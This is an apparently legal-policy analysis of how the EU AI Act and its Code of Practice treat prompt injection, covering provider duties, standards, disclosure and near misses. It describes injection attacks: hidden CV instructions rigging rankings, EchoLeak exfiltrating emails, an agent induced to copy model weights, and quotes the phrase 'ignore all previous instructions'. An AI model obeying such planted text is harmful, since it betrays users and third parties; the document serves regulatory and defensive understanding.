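Before a model goes on the market, the provider must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office under Commitment 7. The report must explain in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the safety and security measures.

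The provider must specify how the model should prioritise different kinds of instructions, and include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything. This requirement is directly relevant to prompt injection, although Samwald and colleagues don't make the connection, because an injection succeeds when text from a stranger overrides this order of priority. With this information, the AI Office can compare the model's intended behaviour with its behaviour in tests.

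The provider should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends a shorter interim report first. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also update a report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to new tools. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the update and a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Adding an email connector to a model that previously had no access to private messages could well count as such a change.

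### Who signed, and what other companies must show

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 first signatories, including those that signed only in part. The safety and security chapter is relevant to only a few of them, because most providers don't have models with systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it would hold back innovation and, according to Euronews, that Europe was taking "the wrong path on AI". xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". TechInformed also noted that no Chinese companies were among the first signatories, and no major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

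Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not the "presumption of conformity" that CSET mentions. Only compliance with a harmonised standard gives that presumption.

A provider that neither follows the Code nor meets a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 sets no further test of adequacy. The provider could write its own procedures, run its own evaluations and present the results. It would be sensible to start by comparing its measures with the Code, since the Commission has already accepted the Code as adequate and would probably ask why any weaker measures were chosen. CSET likewise expects the Code to indicate how thorough other approaches need to be.

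It is uncertain how much signing the Code changes a company's behaviour. CSET considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety and security measures. This is consistent with CSET's view, because the study looked for precedents in published documents and did not assess whether the companies complied. For example, a company can have a policy on risk thresholds that is much vaguer than the Code requires.

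### Whether Article 55 covers prompt injection

Neither Article 55 nor the safety and security chapter mentions prompt injection. The chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of an attack that safeguards must withstand, but a duty to resist jailbreaks doesn't automatically cover injection. A jailbreak defeats the provider's safety rules, whereas an injection can make an assistant do something that no safety rule forbids, such as forwarding an email.

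Point (d), which covers cybersecurity, requires protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, but a prompt injection usually damages neither. EchoLeak put employees' emails and files at risk but left the underlying model unchanged. The measures in the European Commission's *Recital 115* also fit a duty to protect the model from theft and tampering. They include securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling physical and online access, none of which would stop a model from following instructions in a malicious email.

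Commitment 6 of the Code follows the same reading. It covers the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, and its exemptions make sense only for these. Anyone can download public weights, so a provider can stop guarding them against theft. But attackers can also inject prompts into open models, so it would be odd for a commitment meant to protect users from injection to end when the provider publishes the weights. Still, the Code is only evidence of how its drafters and the Commission understand the Act, and it can't narrow the duty in Article 55.

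Even if point (d) protects only the model and its infrastructure, it covers prompt injections that threaten them. For example, a developer's own coding agent might have access to the servers that store unreleased weights, and might read a web page containing an instruction to copy the weights to an outside address. This would be attempted theft by prompt injection. The sandboxes and access limits in Appendix 4 are meant to prevent such theft. The developer would have to secure the agent against this attack even if it had no duty to protect its customers from similar ones.

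Points (a) and (b) can also cover injections that harm users, but only where they pose a systemic risk. An attacker might plant instructions on popular websites so that AI assistants give millions of people false information before an election, which could be harmful manipulation in the Code's sense. An attacker might also hijack agents that are good at hacking and already have passwords to their users' networks, which could contribute to large-scale cyberattacks. An injection that spreads from inbox to inbox and steals private messages does not clearly match any of the four named risks, but the provider would still have to consider it as a possible risk to privacy.

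Prompt injection can fall within the Act's definition of systemic risk even though weak models are also vulnerable to it, often more so. The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, but it concerns the risk of harm, which can depend on capability even when the weakness doesn't. For example, an attacker can do much more damage by hijacking an agent that can find and exploit software flaws than by hijacking an old chatbot. The case is weaker for simple data theft, since even a mediocre email agent can forward a private message. An argument that such theft is a systemic risk would have to rely on the most advanced models running the most widely used and best-connected agents.

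If an injection contributes to a systemic risk, the provider must address it, because point (b) covers the sources of the risk as well as the risk itself. Samwald and colleagues list access to tools and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the possible sources, and the list is open-ended. They also expect providers to consider the software into which others will build the model, as far as providers can foresee it.

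A broader interpretation relies on recital 115, which includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity protection should take into account. Nolte and colleagues equate this with jailbreaking. They also infer that the recital's term "cyberattacks" includes the attacks on AI that Article 15 lists, such as inputs designed to make a model fail. On their reading, the cybersecurity duty in point (d) extends to a model's resistance to hostile inputs. They don't mention prompt injection by name, but it would be hard to exclude it while including those other attacks.

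Other EU law gives this view some support. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include protecting a system's users and other people affected by cyber threats. If the word has the same meaning in Article 55, a provider must do more than prevent theft of its model's weights. Also, training a model to resist injections or filtering them out is in effect a safety measure, and a successful injection circumvents it.

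But the recital can't support a general duty to prevent prompt injection. Its sentence on circumvention covers protection "related to systemic risks associated with malicious use or attacks", so even if circumvention includes every successful injection, the sentence applies only where a systemic risk is involved. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article lacks. Point (d) specifies what the provider must protect, and the Cybersecurity Act's broad definition doesn't remove that limit.

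The text therefore best supports a conditional duty. Under points (a) and (b), a provider must test for prompt injection and reduce it where it could contribute to a systemic risk. Under point (d), the provider must also guard against injections that threaten the model or its infrastructure. Recital 115 may make point (d) a second legal basis in some systemic cases, but it doesn't extend the duty to an ordinary injection that harms one user or one company. A court could still read the duty more broadly, particularly if it gave more weight to the purpose of protecting users than to the wording of point (d).

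The European Commission's publications on AI agents are consistent with this. The Commission places agents' autonomy and tool use under the provider's duty to manage systemic risks, and refers to the parts of the Code about risk sources, safety measures and realistic testing, but not to Commitment 6. But it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and doesn't address prompt injection specifically.

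For a company whose models run popular agents, the condition may make little difference to whether it tests for injection. It has to consider risks to privacy and critical infrastructure, and if it has signed the Code, it must test the model with realistic tools. A company that had never tried to inject its model would struggle to show it had done this properly. The condition matters more after the tests, because a provider may find that some injections still work, conclude that they create no unacceptable systemic risk, and release the model in compliance with Article 55. A customer who then loses confidential files might have a claim under a contract or another law, but the loss alone wouldn't show that the provider had broken the Act.

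### What providers publish about injection

The leading American developers already publish more about prompt injection than the Code expressly requires. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 under the heading "Agentic safety", next to tests of whether the model would help with malicious coding or influence operations. OpenAI reported improved resistance to injection in its overview of GPT-6 Astra, in a passage about how responsibly the model behaves when browsing and in workplace settings. Neither company placed these results under one of the Code's four named risks or under the protection of model weights. This suggests that they see injection mainly as a question of how safely an agent behaves in use, though a heading in a public report is weak evidence of how a company understands its legal duties.

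The published numbers would be useful evidence of compliance with points (a) and (b), but they aren't enough on their own to settle the legal question. For example, TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks on the GPT-5.6 models measure the share of attempts that succeeded in the company's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. To assess systemic risk, a provider would also have to estimate how many agents an attacker could reach, what those agents could do and how quickly anyone would notice.

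A prompt injection result can depend more on the test than on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, most attackers with 200 attempts succeeded. A provider that published only the coding result would report a perfect but misleading score. The Code's requirement to test a model under the conditions of its expected use is therefore one of its most important provisions for prompt injection, even though it was written for systemic risks in general.

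Outsiders can't easily check whether a provider meets that requirement. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. CSET criticises this as too little for public scrutiny. A company can publish detailed prompt injection results in a system card without revealing whether it counts injection as a source of systemic risk. The AI Office can look for this in the full Model Report and ask for more samples from the tests.

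## What Article 15 requires of high-risk systems

A small firm that sells a recruitment assistant built on another company's language model has no duties under Article 55, which binds only the model's developer. The firm's security duty is in Article 15, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 15 is probably the more important of the two for prompt injection, because the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 names only the model and its physical infrastructure, while Article 15 also covers a system's behaviour and outputs.

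### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a set of AI Office slides by Gross, concludes that a high-risk system that isn't cybersecure is by definition not safe under the Act. An authority could therefore act against an insecure system before anyone is hurt.

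Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. That is unfortunate, because prompt injection results vary so much with the test used, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and how accuracy was measured, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that could change them. If the firm knows that hidden text in a CV can affect how its assistant ranks candidates, the employer should be able to read this in the instructions.

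Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers can use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if employers follow the recruitment assistant's rankings and the assistant then learns from their hiring decisions, any bias in the early rankings returns as training data and grows stronger.

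Paragraph 5 is about attacks. Systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or ..." by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI they must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
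- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws, which are strictly speaking weaknesses and not attacks.

### How Article 9 supplies the measure

Article 15 doesn't specify how much security is appropriate. Nolte and colleagues look for the answer in Article 8(1) and two paragraphs of Article 9. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use.

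Under Article 8(1), high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements in light of their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are and take measures against them. Under Article 9(5), any remaining risk must be low enough to be judged acceptable. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the design, as far as technically feasible, then mitigate and control those it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

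Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the requirements affect each other, since a measure that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications a year, 1% of them contain a hidden instruction, and 5% of those instructions work. Five applicants then get a ranking they don't deserve. The provider adds a filter that catches every hidden instruction but also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest CVs. If the assistant rejects every flagged CV, 99 honest applicants are rejected to prevent five undeserved rankings. If it passes flagged CVs to a human reader instead, the filter is probably worth having.

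The provider must also test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Attack success rate can be one of these metrics, and the acceptable rate will depend on the use. One successful attack in a thousand attempts might be tolerable in a tool that sorts applications for a human reader, but probably not in a system that controls a water supply.

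Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so some injections matter less under it than others. Leaking applicants' medical details clearly affects their rights, whereas leaking the employer's sales figures is harder to place among the risks that Article 9 requires the provider to manage, even if it does the employer more damage. Article 15(5) refers to "the risks" without this restriction, so a provider would be unwise to ignore leaks of business data altogether.

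Usually, nobody outside the provider checks these judgements before the product is sold. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, assesses its own compliance, though a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

### Where the law and machine learning measure different things

Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4, on robustness, as covering accidents and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, as covering attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and most work on "adversarial robustness" is about what the Act calls cybersecurity. A provider who searches for evidence using the Act's terms could easily find the wrong papers.

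The division also depends on intent, which the system can't observe. For example, an applicant who writes prompts for a living might quote one in their CV, and the quoted prompt might contain the words "ignore all previous instructions". If the assistant follows that instruction, the failure is the same as in an attack, but it falls under paragraph 4 because nobody attacked the system.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 set different standards. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" is a stricter standard than "appropriate", so the Act would require stronger protection against accidents than against attacks. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that. It seems more sensible to apply the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 to both, and to use Article 9 to judge what is appropriate, though the words "as possible" would then add little.

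Article 15 applies to systems, but researchers mostly test models. A model's score is a poor guide to the performance of a system that also includes filters, a database and a human reviewer, and there is no accepted way to combine the scores of the parts. In EchoLeak, two ordinary web protections failed, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

The Act also lists accuracy and robustness as if they were separate properties, although researchers commonly measure robustness as the accuracy that remains when someone disturbs the input. The Act doesn't define the "lifecycle" over which performance must be consistent. Consistency is hard to achieve with a language model even if nobody changes the system, because attackers keep finding new wording and an attack success rate measured at release can be out of date within months.

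### Whether paragraph 5 covers prompt injection

Prompt injection is not on the list of attacks, but several entries could arguably include it. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard for this paragraph (prEN 18282), defines the terms that the Act leaves open. A draft standard doesn't bind a court, but it shows how specialists asked to implement the paragraph understand it.

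When the assistant follows hidden instructions to put an applicant first, the ranking is wrong, and the applicant designed the input to cause this. In ordinary language, the model has made a mistake, even though it was trained to follow instructions and followed one. A mistake under the Act must be measured against the system's purpose, because otherwise a model trained on bad data could never make one either.

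The technical terms in brackets fit prompt injection less well. CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as noise added to an image. A line of white text in an otherwise normal CV might qualify, but an email written from scratch to hijack an assistant would not. They define model evasion more broadly, as any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs, which describes most injections. However, they define direct and indirect prompt injection separately and cover generative AI in a separate clause, so they evidently don't regard injection as just another kind of evasion.

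Many injections steal information, and how clearly this counts as a **confidentiality attack** depends on whose information it is. The draft's examples are secrets of the AI system itself, such as training data, model parameters and system prompts, so an injection that makes the recruitment assistant reveal its scoring instructions fits exactly. EchoLeak targeted emails and files that Copilot had retrieved to answer a question. The draft has a separate term, "model input theft", for disclosing what goes into a model. It doesn't expressly class this as a confidentiality attack, as it does with theft of the model, but its definition of a confidentiality attack is open-ended and the ordinary meaning of the term would include input theft. An injection that only changes a ranking discloses nothing, so it isn't a confidentiality attack.

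The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces the draft's definition of a **model flaw**. It is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that is exploited to compromise the system's security or intended behaviour, and it can come from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour". This is close to the NCSC's account of prompt injection, in which the cause is the lack of a separate channel for commands. The definition includes design choices, and a weakness shared by every language model is still a weakness in each of them.

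**Data poisoning** is a less obvious candidate. The Act limits it to the training data, which an injection does not alter. The draft extends it to data used "during inference or retrieval processes", which includes material that a system looks up while it works. The EchoLeak email counts as poisoned data under that definition. However, the draft's definition goes beyond the wording of the Act, so basing a legal argument on it would be risky.

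The first sentence of paragraph 5 covers prompt injection even if none of these classifications applies. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability. The applicant is authorised to submit a CV, but not to change how the assistant ranks it. The list that follows is also not exhaustive, because it sets out only what the technical solutions must "include".

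The classification affects which measures a provider has to consider. For a listed attack, they range from preventing the attack to controlling its consequences. If only the general sentence applied, a provider could argue that one good preventive measure was enough. Single defences often fail, so this argument would be weak, but the text doesn't exclude it.

Article 15 may not cover direct injection by the system's own users. A recruiter who talks the employer's assistant into ignoring its rules has permission to use it, and so may not be a "third party". The draft standard doesn't settle this, because its definition of direct prompt injection refers to "an attacker", which could include the recruiter, but its introduction refers to "unauthorized third parties", much as the Act does. If the recruiter isn't a third party, the provider might still have to treat the attack as reasonably foreseeable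 misuse under Article 9. The case for covering indirect injection is strong, because it fits the rest of the sentence in Article 15 so closely that only a very narrow reading of "vulnerabilities" would exclude it.

### What is appropriate when no defence is complete

Article 15 requires appropriate security, which doesn't mean immunity to attack. If it did, no provider could lawfully sell a high-risk system built on a language model. Article 9 allows some risk to remain, provided it is judged acceptable. CEN and CENELEC likewise write that eliminating all cybersecurity risks isn't possible, and that their measures don't guarantee protection against every attack.

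Article 9(5) puts design first, and some design measures are easy to apply to the recruitment assistant. Before the model reads a CV, the software can discard text that a human reader couldn't see. It can process each application separately, so that one CV can't affect the score of another. It can also run without access to email or to other applicants' files. A provider who skipped such steps because prompt injection is unsolved would have trouble showing that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible.

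Limits on permissions best fit this meaning of a design measure. Training and filters only make an attack less likely to work, while a limit enforced by ordinary code holds whatever the injected text says. CEN and CENELEC define "control", the last of the five kinds of measure in paragraph 5, as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack. Restricting what a hijacked system can reach limits those consequences, so it counts as a control.

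To prevent theft and unauthorised actions, a provider could perhaps rely on permissions alone and leave the model as easy to fool as before. Article 15 requires the system to be resilient, and a system can be resilient even if one of its components isn't. But paragraph 5 also protects the system's outputs, and permissions help much less with those. The recruitment assistant's purpose is to rank candidates, so it must have permission to do that, and an injection that falsifies the ranking needs no other permission. The same applies to a system that marks exams or assesses benefit claims. These products need other measures, such as a second check that doesn't read the free text, or a human who decides without simply accepting the system's output.

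This is a problem for much of Annex III. Many of the listed uses involve judging people by documents, and those people often supply the documents themselves and have a reason to cheat. The most reliable defence against prompt injection protects against a different harm from this kind of cheating.

Compliance will therefore depend heavily on the provider's tests. Article 8(1) refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a provider can hardly claim to meet it by running a fixed list of known attacks. An authority could reasonably ask who attacked the system in testing, how many attempts they had, and whether they knew about the defences. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the provider can't lawfully put the system on the market, and David C's advice that a language model may be the wrong tool for some jobs would then have legal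 force.

### When the model belongs to someone else

The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for meeting Article 15, even if another company trained the model. If the recruitment assistant obeys hidden text, the authority will turn to the firm that sells it, and the firm can't defend itself by saying the weakness came with the model. The model's developer may have done everything Article 55 requires, since an injection that favours one applicant falls far short of a systemic risk.

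The firm therefore needs the developer's help, which the written agreement under Article 25(4) is meant to secure. The agreement must give the firm what it needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded Article 25(4) to mention suppliers of an "AI model" expressly. Previously, a developer might have argued that a model was neither a system nor one of the listed tools, services, components and processes, though the word "components" made that hard to argue.

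A useful agreement on prompt injection would give the firm the developer's attack results for conditions like its own, and permission to attack the model itself, which the usual terms of service may forbid. The firm also needs notice before the model changes, because replacing a hosted model overnight can invalidate months of testing, while the firm remains responsible for consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.

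The Act requires such an agreement but leaves its content mostly to the parties. A large developer with thousands of customers will probably offer standard terms, and a small firm will have little power to change them. Article 25(4) also does not transfer any responsibility for Article 15 to the developer. If the contract gives the firm too little information to make its product secure, the firm's only lawful option may be to choose another model.

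The documentation required by Article 53 adds little, because developers of ordinary general-purpose models probably have to disclose the weakness only if they already know about it.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence from its requirement for a written agreement, but it doesn't exempt suppliers of general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open model's weights therefore seems to need an agreement with a publisher who may not know the firm exists. The licence might count as one, though most licences don't cover security testing. The firm also usually gets no documentation under Article 53 unless the model has systemic risk. However, it can attack and retrain the model as much as it likes, and nobody can change the firm's copy without its knowledge.

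Article 25 also covers companies that turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If a consultancy adapts a general office assistant to rank applicants, the consultancy becomes the provider and must meet Article 15. Under the new wording of Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate, which can include giving access for testing and explaining "known limitations and failure modes". That phrase fits prompt injection better than anything in Article 53. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A cautious company will say this in its terms, and the consultancy will then have to find the failure modes on its own.

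### The European standard in late 2026

A harmonised standard could settle many of these doubts in practice, because meeting it brings a presumption of conformity. No such standard exists yet for Article 15(5). CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, were so late with their work on the Act that in October 2025 they adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed it up (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

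CEN and CENELEC released their draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, for comment in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the deadline for public comments in Germany. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard as still under development, and CEN and CENELEC plan to publish it on 12 January 2027.

Publication alone gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act and only then cites it in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be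 ready by about April 2027, some eight months before the first high-risk rules apply. The comments could still delay it further.

Under the draft, the provider first identifies the system's circumstances, weaknesses and threats, then decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. The draft has separate parts on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, each divided into the five kinds of measure in the Act. It covers threats to generative AI in one undivided clause of about a page. That is very short for the weakness that most affects systems built on language models, although the general requirements on adversarial testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) would also apply.

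If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is hard to avoid while defences change every few months, but it makes the presumption of conformity less informative, because two providers could both follow the standard and end up with very different resistance to prompt injection.

The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which other standards cover. Two of the three failures behind EchoLeak were conventional, so a provider could follow every clause on AI and still leave open the route through which the data leaked.

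Another European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), is already available. It covers AI security in general and can help a provider show that it took sensible precautions, but it gives no presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal cites it for Article 15.

Standards will largely decide what "appropriate" means, so it matters who writes them and how. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Companies that build AI have the expertise and staff to sit on the committees that write them, and would clearly benefit from requirements they already meet.

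### Other ways to a presumption

Under Article 42(2), authorities must also presume that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The presumption applies only if the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal, and only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers. A certificate for secure hardware or encrypted storage would not cover how a model handles a CV containing a prompt injection.

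A high-risk system counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, but the European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to repeat it in the AI Act, as the new Article 42(3), to make it more visible.

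This rule probably doesn't save manufacturers much work on prompt injection. The product and the manufacturer's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The European Parliament and Council confirm in a recital that the rule applies only to the extent that the declaration covers Article 15's requirements. A manufacturer that has never tested its system against injection can't truthfully declare that it has reached the appropriate level, so it ends up doing much the same work under the Cyber Resilience Act. Standards for that law are only starting to appear, the first on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

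Many high-risk systems can't use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and it generally doesn't cover services that run entirely in the cloud, as many recruitment tools do.

Article 15 may apply only in part to AI in some regulated products. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where the EU law for that kind of product already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which systems and requirements this affects. If it removes the cybersecurity requirement for a type of medical device, for instance, whether prompt injection is covered would depend on the medical device rules, which lawmakers wrote before language models were in common use.

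## How vulnerabilities must be found, disclosed and fixed

Suppose a few months after the recruitment assistant goes on sale, a researcher discovers a sentence that puts an applicant at the top of the ranking nine times out of ten when it is hidden in their CV. As far as anyone knows, no applicant has used it. In ordinary software security, the researcher would tell the company privately, the company would fix the flaw, and one of them would then publish the details. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

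No article of the AI Act requires a company to run such a procedure, and the Act has no general duty to report a weakness that nobody has exploited. The reporting duties in Articles 55 and 73 apply to serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause. Article 15 does require measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, which would be difficult for a company with no way of receiving reports from outsiders, but it doesn't mention outside researchers or publication. Article 20 comes closest to a duty to report an unexploited flaw, but it covers only high-risk systems.

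### After a high-risk system goes on sale

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance, from deployers or other sources, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It must also write a monitoring plan. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance, according to the legislative alert service BILL.

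Injection is hard to catch this way. If hidden text moves an applicant from fortieth place to first, the employer sees a normal-looking ranking, and the applicants who lost out see nothing. A provider that waits for complaints will probably get none. It could take a sample of CVs, remove any text that a human reader couldn't see, score them again and look for large changes in the scores. The Act doesn't prescribe this or any other method.

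The consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. One successful attack doesn't necessarily give the provider such a reason, because Article 15 tolerates some remaining risk. But if the provider decided before release that it could accept one successful attack in a thousand attempts, an injected sentence that works nine times out of ten is a very strong reason to think the system breaks the Act.

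Article 20(2) can require a provider to report to the authorities before anyone is hurt. If the provider knows that its system "presents a risk", it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. The term "presents a risk" comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, where it covers products that could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The AI Act applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights. A rigged ranking can affect the rights of the other applicants, so the researcher's finding could well be reportable.

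A provider could object that the duty applies only if the system also breaks the Act, because the report must describe "the nature of the non-compliance". This objection helps the provider more when it has already assessed the weakness as acceptable than when attacks exploiting the weakness succeed almost every time.

Even where Article 20 requires a report, the provider doesn't have to publish anything or answer the researcher. Like Article 15, Article 20 applies from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. Article 72 is in the same chapter as Article 73, so its starting date is uncertain for the same reasons and is probably the same.

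### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk have more detailed rules to follow if they have signed the Code. Under Measure 3.5, they must monitor their models after release for signs that a systemic risk has become unacceptable. A developer that also sells products built on its model must monitor the model inside those products. Signatories must consider every monitoring method the measure lists, but they needn't use them all. The methods include anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), log analysis, and searches of software repositories and public forums for patterns of use.

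The same measure requires developers to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Access must include the model's written reasoning, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. For prompt injection, testers could use that version to separate attacks the model itself resists from those only a filter stops.

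Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The Code therefore assumes that the developer has such a procedure. The procedure can't let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

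Thirty business days is about six weeks, much less than the 90 days that many security researchers allow. Microsoft needed about four months to repair EchoLeak. Under the Code's limit, the researchers could have published a working attack on Copilot by mid-March 2025, roughly two months before the repair was complete, unless Microsoft had shown exceptional reasons for a delay. A short limit puts pressure on developers, but it suits a faulty line of code better than a weakness that takes months of retraining to fix.

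The protection is also limited to independent external evaluators, whom the developer selects using published criteria, and it exists to help assess systemic risk. A researcher who looks for injections without an invitation gets no protection from the Code and has to rely on the company's own terms or on national law.

Appendix 4 of the Code calls for regular software updates, outside reviews, a secure channel for outsiders to report security problems and, as appropriate to the systemic risks, competitive bug bounties for internet-facing services. But all these measures serve the Security Goal, which is to protect the model from theft and intrusion. A developer could therefore follow them with a bounty that pays for finding a route to the model's weights but not for finding a way to hijack a customer's agent.

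### Near misses

The Code, unlike the Act, also covers near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have materialised but didn't. For example, an injected instruction might make an agent at a waterworks prepare to shut down a city's main pump, but an engineer refuses to approve the action. The developer of the agent's model should want to know about this even though nobody lost water.

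Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three measures that involve near misses. Measure 2.1 requires the developer to consider them when identifying systemic risks. Measure 1.3 requires it to reassess its Safety and Security Framework if near misses are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report if near misses materially undermine the case for the model's safety, and the developer must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's approval. A fourth, Measure 9.2, requires serious incident reports to include related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

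Measures 1.3 and 7.6 also cover near misses with similar models, so a developer may have to reconsider its own model after a competitor's near miss. But no measure requires developers to report a near miss separately. The AI Office learns of one only if the developer decides that it changes the risk assessment, or if a related serious incident follows.

A flaw that nobody has exploited is probably not a near miss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish issues, which are conditions that make harm possible, from incidents, which are events that caused harm or could have. The sentence in the CV is an issue, and the refused shutdown is an incident. The Code's word "situation" might be broad enough to cover both, but Measures 1.3 and 7.6 refer to near misses that "have occurred", which suggests an event. The distinction doesn't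 always matter, because Measure 7.6 also requires an update when other developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. A powerful new injection technique could trigger that requirement before anyone uses it in a real attack.

Companies may not record their near misses candidly. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems combine learning from mistakes with holding companies responsible, since people report less when a report can lead to a fine. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. In the EU, the Commission both receives the updated Model Reports and imposes the fines. Wei and Heim excluded incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but companies have much the same incentive to keep quiet about those.

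### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

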